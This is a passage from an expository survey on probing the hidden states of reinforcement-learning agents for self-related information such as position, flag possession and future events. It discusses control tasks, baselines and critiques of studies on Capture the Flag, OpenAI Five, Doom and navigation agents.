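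Exchanging whole episodes can also expose the frame-level leak. If the researcher has mistakenly split the data by frames and the shuffled labels still change slowly, a probe can copy them from neighbouring frames, and the control will score suspiciously well. Shuffling frame by frame would hide the mistake, because neighbouring frames would no longer share a label. Some researchers also report error relative to the control. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, for example, express their decoding errors for the world models DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel as percentages of the error on shuffled targets.

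### Control tasks and what a score can support

Hewitt and Liang designed a stricter test of the probe. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector that depends on its sentence, to label each word's part of speech from 45 options. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always have label 17. These labels follow no grammatical rule, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

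A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The network was a tenth of a point more accurate on the real task but far more able to memorize. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by just a tenth of a point. Dropout, a popular method that randomly disables units during training, did not reliably help.

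A trained and an untrained network can support similar probe scores for different reasons, so a narrow margin over random weights does not prove that training was irrelevant. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe reached 96.3% on an untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, but selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. They infer from this difference that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognizing individual words.

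Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks because the ideal model for one is a pure memorizer, which makes the task unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity gave the wrong ranking. Its method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task, so it looked like the least selective probe, though the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The ranking was wrong because it assumed that success on a random task can be credited to the probe alone.

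The same problem would arise with agents. We could assign a random colour to each cell of a fixed maze and train a probe to predict the colour of the cell the agent is in. A high score might mean that the probe memorizes easily, but it might also mean that the hidden state distinguishes every cell, which is what a study of self-location is meant to detect. If each episode has a new maze, the cells never recur, so the control makes no sense. Shuffling by episode and by step number is usually more practical.

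*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how hard it is to extract labels from activations by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. Labels that are easy to extract give a short code, while random labels give a long one even if the probe eventually learns them.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the debate and starts by asking whether a probe score of 87.8 is high or low. Besides baselines, he recommends comparing the probe with an upper bound, such as a model trained to predict the fact directly from the input. For an agent's position, this would be a network trained on the full history of observations and actions. If even that network is off by five cells, an error of six cells is a good result for the probe.

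Belinkov concludes that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to support, but that comparisons of how easily a probe can extract a fact are more secure. He also describes an experiment in which probes could learn to predict a property that was useless for the original task because it had the same value in every training example. This is another reason to test by intervention whether a model uses the information a probe finds.

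Some methods don't fit a probe. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, studied a world model of two balls, one moved by the agent's actions and one moving by itself. For each ball, they took pairs of frames and correlated the distance between the latent states with the distance between the ball's positions. The correlation was 0.4006 for the independent ball and −0.0008 for the controlled one. This method has no probe that could memorize anything, but if only a few entries of the latent state encoded the controlled ball, they might hardly affect the overall distance, and a fitted probe could still find them.

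A null result from a probe is informative only if the probe could have detected the signal. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) calculates how strong a signal must be for a linear probe to detect it. A simpler check is to run the same pipeline on information the network certainly has, such as the action it is about to take. If that probe also fails, the problem is probably in the experiment.

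### Location from networks that never learned to navigate

*The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* (Luo, Mok and Love, 2024) shows how much of an apparent sense of place can come from vision alone. Some cells in animals' brains fire at particular places, near walls, or when the head points in a certain direction. Luo and colleagues asked whether networks with no connection to navigation would contain similar units, and whether location could be decoded from those networks.

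They built a virtual laboratory and laid out a 17 by 17 grid of locations in a square area inside it. At each location, a simulated camera took 24 pictures, one every 15 degrees, for 6,936 in all. They fed each picture separately into three networks designed to recognize objects in photographs: two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and a vision transformer. They tested each network with its trained weights and with random ones. None of the networks had memory or received information about movement.

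Linear regressions with a penalty on large weights then predicted the camera's coordinates, its heading and its distance to the nearest wall. Even when the training data came from only 30% of the locations, all three predictions on unseen locations were far better than two baselines that ignored the picture: a random guess and a fixed guess, such as the centre of the area. (Always guessing the centre of a square gives an average error of roughly 40% of its side.) The untrained networks also beat both baselines, although the trained VGG-16 did better than the untrained one. Many units met the usual criteria for place, border or head-direction cells, but removing the units that fitted those criteria best and refitting the regression made little difference to the decoding.

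Nearby locations have similar views, so a linear regression can interpolate location from a random network that preserves this similarity. With 30% of the grid in the training set, about 94% of interior test locations have at least one training location among their eight neighbours. The regression also learns this room's coordinate system from the training labels, so the decoded map comes from the probe as much as from the network.

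eLife published *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* with an assessment that called the direct evidence for its conclusions "incomplete". One reviewer suspected that distinctive edges on the walls made the room unusually easy to decode. Another objected that linear decoding from many units is a weak test of spatial information, and that the study needed to show that the brain's cells do no better than a null model, not just that such a model exists. A reviewer also noted that animals' spatial cells keep working in the dark, where a purely visual network would have no input. Luo and colleagues replied that they were offering a null hypothesis, not a model of the brain.

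I think the reviewers are right about brains, but for artificial agents we need the null hypothesis. Decoding an agent's position from first-person views of a familiar, distinctive room is no evidence that the agent learned to locate itself, because a probe of a network with random weights might do as well. To support a claim of learned self-location, the probe must do clearly better on the trained agent than on an untrained network given the same views. The evidence is stronger if the layout is new to both the agent and the probe, or if the current view could come from several locations.

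### An invented example: is the agent carrying the key?

The following numbers are invented. An agent explores a small dungeon, picks up a key by walking over it, and later opens a door. It carries the key in 20% of frames. One version of the game shows a key icon on the screen while the agent has the key, and the other has no icon. A researcher trains a separate agent on each version and fits logistic-regression probes, splitting the data by whole episodes.

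| Source of the prediction | Icon: accuracy | Icon: F1 | Icon: AUC | No icon: accuracy | No icon: F1 | No icon: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 98% | 0.95 | 0.99 | 92% | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Current screen image | 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 81% | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Untrained network | 96% | 0.90 | 0.97 | 82% | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Step number and past actions | 86% | 0.59 | 0.83 | 86% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
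| Always "no key" | 80% | 0 | 0.50 | 80% | 0 | 0.50 |

The evidence that the agent keeps track of the key is stronger without the icon, even though the top row shows a higher score with it. With the icon, the screen image predicts the flag at least as well as the trained network does, and a network with random weights comes close, so there is no sign that training taught the agent to keep track of the key. Without the icon, the current image predicts the flag poorly, and the untrained network does little better. The trained network's AUC of 0.94 is well above both and also exceeds the 0.83 obtained from timing and past actions, so this agent most likely remembers picking up the key.

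Accuracy alone would have been misleading, since never predicting a key gives 80% and the probe on the screen image reaches only 81%. F1 can also mislead, because always predicting a key would score 0.33, more than the probes on the screen image (0.24) or the untrained network (0.31), which rarely predict a key at the thresholds they use. AUC does not depend on the threshold, and it shows that both probes have found a weak signal, perhaps that the agent tends to be near the door when it has the key.

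The researcher should still put error bars on the gap between 0.94 and 0.83. The agent picks up the key at most once per episode, so 200 test episodes contain at most 200 independent pickups, even if they contain 100,000 frames.

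## What probes found in Capture the Flag and Dota 2 agents

The best-known probing study of a game-playing agent also concerns an object the agent carries, a flag. Jaderberg and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the 1999 shooter Quake III Arena, then fitted probes to the agents' memory. They released the study in 2018 and published it in *Science* in 2019. Also in 2019, researchers at OpenAI looked for predictions of the future in the memory of an agent that plays Dota 2, and a group in Lyon examined the memory of an agent in Doom. These agents are all old now, and the studies matter mostly for their methods.

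In Capture the Flag, two teams of two players compete for five minutes. A player scores by touching the opponents' flag, carrying it home and running into its own flag, which must be at base. Players can also tag opponents. A tagged player drops any flag it is carrying and returns to base after a delay. The dropped flag counts as stray until someone touches it. Each agent receives a first-person image of 84 by 84 pixels 15 times a second, so a match lasts 4,500 steps. The walls, bases and flags change position from match to match. Even after twelve hours of practice, two professional games testers won only 25% of their games against a pair of the best agents.

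### A memory with two speeds

The strongest agent, FTW (short for "For The Win"), has two recurrent networks. The fast one updates its hidden state at every step. Leaving out a few minor inputs, the update is

$h^{\text{fast}}_t = g(u_t,\; a_{t-1},\; r_{t-1},\; h^{\text{slow}}_t,\; h^{\text{fast}}_{t-1})$,

where $u_t$ is the encoded image, $a_{t-1}$ the previous action and $r_{t-1}$ the previous reward. The slow network updates only once every 5 to 20 steps, and it receives the fast network's hidden state instead of the image.

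At each step the fast network produces a partly random vector $z_t$, and the agent computes its action from that vector. The slow network predicts $z_t$, and training penalizes differences between the prediction and what the fast network produces. This encourages the slow network to keep information that stays useful for many steps. Both networks can also read from and write to an external memory, a table of stored records.

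The probes read the two hidden states together, so they could miss a fact stored in the external memory until the agent retrieved it. They could also find a fact that never affected behaviour, because the hidden states affect the agent's choice of action only through $z_t$, and some of their contents may not reach $z_t$.

### Two hundred questions

Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game and asked each one at five moments, from 20 frames before the current frame to 20 frames after it, which gave the 200 features. For each feature they fitted a logistic regression that weighted the "yes" and "no" cases equally, using 4.5 million game situations, the number of steps in 1,000 full matches. They divided the matches into three groups and tested a probe on each group after training it on the other two. Because the game generates a new indoor map for every match, these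 probes could not succeed by matching views to places in the training data, as a decoder could in ForageWorld.

Many of the 200 features overlap, because twenty frames is at most 1.3 seconds of play and a player who has the flag now almost always had it a second ago. The short interval also makes the questions about the future easier. A player who will be in the opponents' base within a second is usually already running towards its entrance, so a probe may need little more than the current view and the action the agent is about to take.

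### The scores and the order of learning

In the study's main numerical result, a probe on the FTW agent identified when both flags were stray with an AUC of 91%, compared with 70% for a baseline agent that had learned by playing against copies of itself. Jaderberg and colleagues give this as an example of how well the FTW agent encodes features related to the past.

The baseline agent received the same kind of images, so the images alone can't explain the gap. But the two agents differed in architecture, training method and skill, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the two-speed memory contributed. The FTW agent has two recurrent networks and the baseline has one, which may have given the FTW agent's probe more activations to use. If each agent's probe used recordings of that agent's own matches, the game situations differed too.

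Comparing the same agent at different stages of training avoids most of these problems. The FTW agent first acquired information about its own base, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later about tagging and its teammate's situation. This order roughly follows the agent's rewards, which DeepMind allowed to evolve during training. Early on, picking up the opponents' flag earned a large reward. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled. The agent may have learned to represent whatever was being rewarded at the time, although its own base was also the easiest thing to learn about, since every player starts there.

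Jaderberg and colleagues stress that they never explicitly trained the agents to model this knowledge, and say that it emerged purely through reinforcement learning. The probes' labels played no part in training, but the training signal was more closely related to what the probes tested than this description suggests. Seven of the 13 kinds of event that produced rewards were things the agent did or that happened to it, such as picking up the flag or being tagged while carrying it. Training also included an auxiliary loss for predicting rewards. Keeping track of its own flag would directly help an agent predict these rewards.

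### What the agent could already see

Every player in Capture the Flag can see its team, shield and flag status on the screen. A successful probe for "Do I have the flag?" is therefore weak evidence of memory, as in the version of the invented key game that displays an icon. The same applies to the shield, the closest thing to health in the study. The display may even have contributed to the result about stray flags.

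One of the study's saliency examples suggests that the agent used this display to help determine whether an opponent was holding a flag. A neuron that encodes this was at first most sensitive to the part of the image that contained the flag carrier, and two steps later to both opponents. After another two steps, by which time someone had tagged the carrier and the flag was back at its base, the neuron was most sensitive to the display. However, this is a single selected example, and saliency maps are hard to interpret, as the Seaquest study found.

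A distinctive reward could also indicate that the agent had just picked up the flag. The agents had no direct access to the list of events, but different events could produce rewards of different sizes, and the fast network received the reward as an input one step later. The network would then have to remember the pickup, so a probe that succeeded because of this signal would at least have detected some memory.

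The agent can also see roughly where it is. On indoor maps, the red team's base has red walls, the blue team's base has blue walls, empty rooms are grey and narrow corridors are yellow. The agent can therefore tell what kind of room it is in from the colour of the nearest wall, and whose base it is in by comparing that colour with its own team's colour.

Jaderberg and colleagues' best-known picture plots the FTW agent's hidden states using t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional vectors as points on a plane and tries to keep similar vectors close together. The states formed clusters according to who had the flags, what kind of room the agent was in, and whether it was waiting to respawn after a tag. Wall colours and a status display could produce much of the same grouping, so the clusters do not by themselves show that the agent represents its own condition. They do show that these facts account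 for much of the variation in the hidden state. The clusters were less coherent in a baseline agent that had also learned through self-play, especially for flag possession, so the FTW agent's training and architecture probably made those facts more prominent.

A probe on the raw images would have helped separate the two explanations. The study included an untrained FTW agent, whose scores are a better baseline than 50% because random weights can preserve much of what is on the screen. A more decisive experiment would remove the status display, paint every room the same colour and train the agent again. If a probe could still detect that the agent was carrying a flag several seconds after picking it up, that would be good evidence that the agent remembered picking it up.

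The agent's use of its external memory is harder to explain by what is on the screen. On 1,000 generated maps, Jaderberg and colleagues recorded where the agent was when it stored the memories it later read most often. By the end of training, it read memories from near its own base and from just outside the opponents' base more often than random recall would predict. In one match, the agent at first recalled its recent path, but later, in almost the same situation, it recalled entering the opponents' base.

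The recall pattern is somewhat closer than a probe result to evidence that the agent uses the information, because reading from memory is a step in the agent's own computation, while a probe is something the researcher adds. But the pattern does not show what the records contain. A record made at the entrance to a base might hold an estimate of the agent's position, or just the appearance of the doorway.

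### Single neurons and the 97% bar

Jaderberg and colleagues also looked for individual neurons that encode a fact. They recorded 450,000 steps from 100 matches against a scripted opponent. For each fact, they used a one-step decision tree to find the neuron and threshold that best separated "yes" from "no". If this rule was more than 97% accurate, they called the neuron distinctly selective. The FTW agent had four such neurons and the self-play agent had two. One of the four was active if and only if the agent's teammate was holding the flag. After 45,000 training matches, this information was spread over many neurons, but by about 200,000 matches a single neuron represented it.

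A 97% accuracy threshold is demanding for common states but almost meaningless for rare ones. If a state holds in 30% of steps, a rule that meets the threshold can miss at most a tenth of the positive cases. If it holds in 5% of steps, a rule can miss half of the positive cases, raise no false alarms and still be 97.5% accurate. If it holds in only 2%, a rule that always outputs "no" is 98% accurate, so every neuron in the network would pass. The same is true of any state that holds in less than 3% of steps, which is less than nine seconds of a five-minute match.

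The neurons described in the preprint respond to the teammate holding a flag and to an opponent holding the agent's flag, neither of which is a state of the agent's own avatar. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's post about the version in *Science*, also shows a neuron for "agent is respawning", which is a state of the avatar. Accuracy can mislead for a state as brief as respawning. It is probably more meaningful for a teammate carrying a flag across the map, which takes longer and which strong agents do often. For selective neurons, the preprint also plots the activations separately for each situation. Well-separated distributions are much better evidence than accuracy, because they don't depend on how rare the state is.

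A neuron that tracks whether a teammate has the flag is weak evidence that the network separates itself from others, and it does not prove that the network has a self. The agent has to track this to choose between escorting the teammate and defending the base, and it could learn to do so without any wider distinction between itself and others.

The study also reports no interventions on the probed features, so it does not establish that the agent used any of them. Jaderberg and colleagues did change other things. They reduced the agent's tagging accuracy from 80% to about the human level of 48%, and in later work delayed its view of the game by 267 milliseconds. These changes show how much of its success came from aim and quick reactions.

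In Capture the Flag, an agent should head for the opponents' base until it picks up their flag, and then for its own. This change in behavior would have made the game especially suitable for an intervention on the agent's representation of holding the flag. Jaderberg and colleagues had already done a calculation that could have served as a starting point. For each feature, they subtracted the average hidden state when the answer was "no" from the average when it was "yes", and used these differences to draw maps of the network's responses. Adding the difference for "I have the flag" to the hidden state of an agent without the flag, and watching whether it headed for its own base, would have tested whether that information guides its route.

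### Predicting a Dota hero's future

Dota 2 is a strategy game in which two teams of five players each control a "hero" and try to destroy the other side's base. OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions in April 2019, ran five copies of one network, one for each hero. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), each copy has its own hidden state of 4,096 units and receives about 16,000 numbers at every step instead of an image. The copies have the same weights and almost the same inputs. Their inputs differ in an indicator of which hero each copy controls and in a few quantities that depend on the hero, such as its distance to every other unit.

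In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small nonlinear networks, called hidden state decoders, to predict future events from the agent's hidden state. There would be little point in probing for its hero's health, position or items, since all three are in the input.

| Predicted fact | Whom it concerns | Inputs that could help |
|---|---|---|
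| Future gold | This hero | Its current gold |
| Final rank within the team by resources collected | This hero and its teammates | The team's current gold; which heroes are playing |
| Kills and deaths | This hero | Positions and recent health of visible heroes |
| Reaching a region of the map | This hero | Its position and direction |
| Helping to destroy an enemy building | This hero | Distance to the building; the building's health |
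| Losing an allied building | The opposing team | Positions of visible enemies; the building's health |
| Winning the match | The whole team | Nearly everything |

Labelling these events was awkward because OpenAI trained the system on slices of 34 seconds, and many of the events lay beyond the end of a slice. Raiman and colleagues solved this by working backwards. If $x_t$ is 1 when an event occurs and 0 otherwise, the label is

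$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\; x_t)$, with $\gamma = 1 - \tfrac{1}{900}$.

The decoder's prediction replaces the unknown next label at the end of a slice. A step lasts about 0.13 seconds, so an event 30 seconds away has a label of about 0.78, and one 90 seconds away about 0.47. These values combine how likely an event is with how soon it will happen. An output of 0.4 could mean that an event is certain to happen in 110 seconds or that it has an even chance of happening in 27 seconds.

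Raiman and colleagues converted the decoders' outputs into yes-or-no predictions and measured recall and F1 on 1,000 self-play games. Predictions of the team's own objectives peaked after about 10,000 versions of the network, while predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving until the last, version 56,000. Both sets of predictions concern much the same events from opposite sides, because in self-play each building that one team destroys is a building the other team loses. The difference may mean that it takes longer to learn to anticipate an opponent, whose position and intentions are partly hidden.

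"Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five" reports evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead, with earlier predictions possible from later versions of the network. But its measure favours long horizons because it uses the earliest moment at which the decoder correctly predicted an event. If the decoder predicted an attack 90 seconds ahead, dropped the prediction and returned to it just before the attack, the prediction would count as 90 seconds early. A fairer measure would be how often predictions made at each lead time are right.

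In one match against the world champions, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. In another, they predicted an attack on a tower inside the enemy base, but the prediction disappeared when an enemy hero came to defend the tower. The predicted chance of a hero's death rose when enemies closed in and fell as the hero escaped.

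Berner and colleagues report the most interesting case for self-related information. When two heroes attacked a tower, the decoders' predictions that each would help destroy it went up. Enemy heroes then chased them away, and the predictions fell to zero. Half a minute later, minor units that no player controls destroyed the tower anyway. The decoders had tracked the heroes' own part in the attack rather than whether the tower would survive. In other cases, the predictions stayed low for one or two heroes who were busy elsewhere on the map while the rest of the team attacked.

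However, a decoder could make this distinction without finding a plan. Each copy of the network receives its hero's position, and a hero far from a tower is unlikely to help destroy it. Berner and colleagues ask whether the agent plans to attack a tower or "opportunistically" does as much damage as it can, but an accurate forecast is compatible with both. A decoder trained only on the observations would have shown how much could be predicted from the game state alone. The improvement over training suggests that the network learned something useful for these predictions, but this evidence is weaker if each version played its own games, because stronger players may also be more predictable.

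Some of the predicted facts were also close to the training objective. The agent's reward included terms for dying and collecting resources, and the network had to estimate its total future reward from the same hidden state that the decoders used. A decoder for the hero's deaths therefore predicts part of what the network was already learning to predict. Unlike the other decoders that Berner and colleagues describe, the win predictor also sent a weak training signal back into the main network, so its success partly reflects direct training.

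The system used one of these self-related predictions through a script that people had written. The script used each hero's predicted rank within the team to decide which heroes should buy items that benefit everyone, a job that human teams give to their poorest players. A hero with a low predicted rank had to spend more of its gold on others, which may have helped make the prediction come true. This does not show that the network itself used the information, because only the script acted on it.

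### Reading a Doom agent's memory by eye

In *DRLViz*, Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019) built a tool that displays an agent's memory as a coloured grid, with one row for each of 128 units and one column for each time step. They did not fit probes. The tool also shows the agent's view, path, health and choices. Their main example is an agent in ViZDoom, a research version of Doom, that must collect four items in a fixed order: green armour, red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere. Taking an item out of turn kills the agent. Three experts each spent 35 minutes exploring the agent's memory over 20 recorded episodes.

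One of them noticed two units that changed around the time the agent collected the health pack and then kept their values until the episode ended. He interpreted them as flags indicating that the agent had the health pack and should now look for the sphere. He had designed both the agent and the task, so he was well placed to judge, but he had also been the main collaborator on the tool.

His interpretation is plausible, but the units became active four steps before the agent reached the health pack, and a record of having collected it should not appear in advance. The units may instead have encoded that the health pack was very close, or that the agent was about to switch targets. These possibilities are hard to separate after the agent collects the health pack because its next target is always the sphere. A unit that encodes what the agent has collected and one that encodes what it is looking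 for would therefore behave identically for the rest of the episode.

Selection is also a problem, because the expert had sorted the 128 units by how much they changed during the interval, which will nearly always put something striking at the top. Another expert had to revise his first interpretation of a unit that seemed to encode whether the agent had seen the green armour. After looking at other episodes, he concluded that it responded to either armour, and added that it also encoded whether the agent had collected the green one. Jaunet and colleagues say that such findings are hints for forming hypotheses, which need statistical tests elsewhere.

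They also tried a crude intervention on a different agent, which had 512 memory units and a simpler task of collecting health packs to survive. They kept the most active half of the units and set the rest to zero. Over 100 episodes, the agent survived for an average of 494 steps, compared with 504 with its full memory, and collected 37.9 health packs, compared with 37.6. Half of its memory was close to unnecessary for this task. This is a reason for some caution about the flags, because a unit can change its value at a suggestive moment without affecting what the agent does. A more direct test would have been to zero the two flag units in the original agent and check whether it then went back to look for a health pack.

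### Agents probed since

Later researchers have applied similar methods to many other agents, but often to study what the agents represent about their surroundings or the future rather than their own present condition. Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) trained agents in a 3D room full of objects to predict what they would observe. They then probed the agents' internal states with questions in simple English, using a single question-answering network instead of separate yes-or-no probes. One decoder can cover many facts this way, but a network that can process questions also has more capacity to compute the answers itself.

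The 91% and 70% scores came from comparing memory designs, and later work has made similar comparisons. *CORA*, from November 2026, used linear probes to test whether agents in a grid world remembered which of two objects they had seen. The probes were right 98.8% of the time for the new memory design and 80.2% for a standard alternative. The object is no longer in view when the agent needs the information, so these scores are better evidence of memory than scores from probing for a flag on the screen. However, they concern what the agent saw rather than its own condition.

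Later papers have also probed agents for information about their future. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* probed a Sokoban agent for the squares it would later step on, and *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) probed driving agents for their plans and their predictions about surrounding vehicles. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) tested whether an agent's hidden state just before an action predicts that the agent will soon need something from its memory. It compares its probes with predictions from observable metadata and from the surface text, the kind of check that the OpenAI Five decoders lacked. It describes its claims as predictive rather than causal.

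## Probing navigation and foraging agents for their own position

Researchers have probed agents for their own position more than for any other self-related variable, largely because the simulator records position exactly at every step, a first-person view rarely shows it directly, and an agent can hardly return to a place without some idea of where it is. Researchers can also compare a network's activations with decades of recordings from animals' brains.

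### Adding up movements and turns

Path integration, the summing of one's own movements, is simple if the agent knows each movement as so many steps north or east. An agent that senses only how far it moved and how much it turned also has to track its heading. If it turns by $\omega_t$ and then moves forward by $d_t$, its heading $\theta$ and position $x$ change as follows:

$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \omega_t$,

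$x_{t+1} = x_t + d_t\,(\cos\theta_{t+1},\ \sin\theta_{t+1})$.

An agent that misjudges its heading by 5 degrees will misplace itself by 8.7 metres after walking 100 metres in a straight line, even if it measures the distance perfectly. Errors in distance matter less if they are random, because they partly cancel. An independent error of 1 centimetre per step typically grows to about 32 centimetres after 1,000 steps, whereas the same error always in one direction grows to 10 metres. Agents that can see landmarks can use them to correct their position estimate.

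A network that path-integrates needs a pattern of activations $g(x)$ for each position and a rule $f$ for updating the pattern after a movement. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, write this as

$g(x + \Delta x) = f(g(x), \Delta x)$.

Some researchers train networks to do this directly. Others train agents to reach goals and then check whether they track their position anyway.

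### A decoder that follows the agent through a maze

In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents in 3D mazes with fixed layouts. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, after which the agent reappeared at a random place and had to find the goal again. The goal never moved in some mazes and moved between episodes in others.

Mirowski and colleagues divided each maze into between 50 and 135 cells and trained a linear classifier to estimate the probability that the agent was in each cell, using the activations of the agent's last recurrent layer. For an agent without memory, they used the last image-processing layer. Training the decoder did not change the agent. In an example from a small maze, the decoder at first spread its probability over many cells, then settled on nearly the right position as the agent saw more of the maze. Its uncertainty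 jumped whenever the agent reappeared somewhere new, then fell again.

This pattern suggests that the agent located itself by recognizing parts of a maze it knew from training. Path integration can't work across a random relocation, because no movement connects the old position to the new one. Strictly speaking, the uncertainty is the decoder's, but the jump shows that the decoder was not relying on a routine that repeats in every episode.

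The table compares the best agent of each type in three of the five mazes. The "navigation" agents had two stacked recurrent layers and received their own velocity, last action and last reward as extra inputs. They also trained on auxiliary losses. One was for predicting the depth of the scene, either from the image-processing layers or from memory. Another was for predicting loop closure, which is whether the agent had returned to a place it visited earlier in the episode.

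| Maze | Agent | Position decoded correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed goal | No memory | 64.3% | 84 |
| | Plain LSTM | 88.6% | 110 |
| | Navigation, depth from memory | 95.4% | 122 |
| Large, moving goal | No memory | 30.0% | 77 |
| | Plain LSTM | 33.4% | 51 |
| | Navigation, depth from memory | 72.4% | 109 |
| | Navigation, all auxiliary losses | 81.5% | 102 |
| I-maze | No memory | 42.2% | 102 |
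| | Plain LSTM | 87.8% | 203 |
| | Navigation, depth from image layers and loop closure | 68.5% | 252 |
| | Navigation, depth from memory | 62.3% | 269 |

An LSTM is a common type of recurrent network. The agent without memory is a rough baseline for how much position information the current view contains. Its accuracy of 64.3% in the small maze is far above the 2% expected from guessing among 50 cells, so recognizing views provided much of the position information there, as it did for the untrained vision networks in Luo and colleagues' virtual room.

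Mirowski and colleagues observe that position accuracy and score seem to be correlated. This holds in the small maze but clearly not in the I-maze, which has a central corridor with two arms at each end and a goal hidden in one of the four. There, the decoder identified the plain LSTM agent's position 87.8% of the time and the navigation agent's only 68.5%, yet the navigation agent scored 252 to the LSTM agent's 203. The navigation agent also returned to the goal faster after first finding it, in 2.7 seconds on average compared with 3.2.

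They attribute this to the maze's symmetry. Its opposite branches look nearly identical, and the same actions (go straight, then turn left twice) lead to the top-left arm from one direction and to the bottom-right arm from the other. An agent can therefore use one routine for both arms and does not need to represent which end of the maze it is in. A t-SNE plot of the agents' memories supports this explanation. The plain LSTM's activations formed four clusters, one for each goal location, while the navigation agent's formed two main clusters, each covering a pair of diagonally opposite arms.

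This explanation is plausible. If it is correct, most of the decoder's errors should fall on the matching cell at the opposite end of the maze. However, the decoder read only the upper of the navigation agent's two recurrent layers. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that the lower layer supplied information about the current goal, and it may also have carried some of the missing position information. Either way, an agent can navigate very well even when a linear decoder often gets its position wrong.

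The auxiliary losses also make it harder to claim that the agent's position information arose from reward alone. To label loop closures, Mirowski and colleagues summed the agent's velocity over time and checked whether it had come back near an earlier point. The loop-closure target therefore depends on the agent's own position, though predicting it doesn't require coordinates. In the large maze with a moving goal, position was most decodable in the agent trained with loop closure and both depth losses, but that agent didn't get the highest score.

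### Agents that navigate without sight

Wijmans and colleagues studied agents that had no vision. The agents moved through 3D copies of real houses by going forward 25 centimetres or turning 10 degrees at a time, and reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses they had never encountered. A sensor already gave the agents their current position, so a probe for it would only have recovered an input. The researchers instead tested whether the agents' memory contained their past and future positions and the layout of the house.

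For past and future positions, Wijmans and colleagues trained a small three-layer network for each time offset $k$ to predict the displacement $s_{t+k} - s_t$ from the memory at time $t$. As a control, they trained other decoders on memories from the wrong episode. For positions 100 steps in the past, the average error was 1.0 metre, against 3.2 metres for the control. Predictions of the future beat the control at 10 steps, but not over long periods. The decoders did especially badly when the agent was about to turn back. Wijmans and colleagues point out that the agent would not have taken a route if it had known it would have to backtrack.

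The control rules out a general bias in the task, but the decoder could still infer past positions from the current one, which is in the agent's input. For example, an agent that is now 10 metres east of its start was probably less far east 100 steps ago. A decoder trained only on the current observation would therefore beat the mismatched memories, and it would be a better baseline for claims about remembered positions.

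The same problem affects the study's finding that the agents "forget" excursions, which are detours that loop back on themselves. Decoders were less accurate about positions on these detours than about positions elsewhere on the path. We would expect this if the agent's memory discards detours, but a decoder that guessed points between the start and the current position would make similar mistakes.

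The evidence that the agents remembered the layout is stronger, because the layout is not in the input. Wijmans and colleagues trained a larger network, the decoder, to draw a map of open and blocked space within 2.5 metres of the agent's path from the agent's final memory. They scored each map by intersection over union, which is the area marked in both the predicted and true maps divided by the area marked in either. Maps from trained agents averaged 32.5%, against 12.5% for an untrained agent moved along the same paths. Some of the detail came from what the decoder had learned about houses in general. For example, when an agent had followed one wall, the decoder tended to draw a parallel wall, as in a corridor.

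The result did not clearly extend to agents with a depth camera. The untrained network scored slightly higher than the trained one on intersection over union (42.9% against 40.1%), but lower on accuracy balanced between open and blocked space (53.1% against 61.8%). An agent that can see the walls has less reason to remember them, and Wijmans and colleagues suggest that maps develop only when the task allows no easier solution.

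A second blind agent was also given the first agent's final memory and had to reach the same goal from the same starting point. Its paths were 85.0% as efficient as the shortest route, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. The fairest comparison is with second agents that received an empty memory or one from an untrained network, and the agent with the trained memory scored 13 percentage points higher than both. The second agent was trained to use such memories, so the experiment shows that the information is usable but does not prove that the first agent used it the same way.

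In a variation that comes close to a direct test of path integration, Wijmans and colleagues switched off the second agent's position sensor, leaving it with only the inherited memory and a record of its last action. The agent had to keep count of its steps and turns, and allow for collisions it could not sense. It often succeeded over distances of up to 5 metres, but only after training with extra rewards for turning in the right direction.

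### Grid-like units and what produces them

A grid cell in an animal's brain fires at many locations, which form a regular triangular lattice across the floor, whereas a place cell fires at only one or a few. Grid cells come in groups called modules. The lattices of cells in the same module have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another, and the spacing differs between modules.

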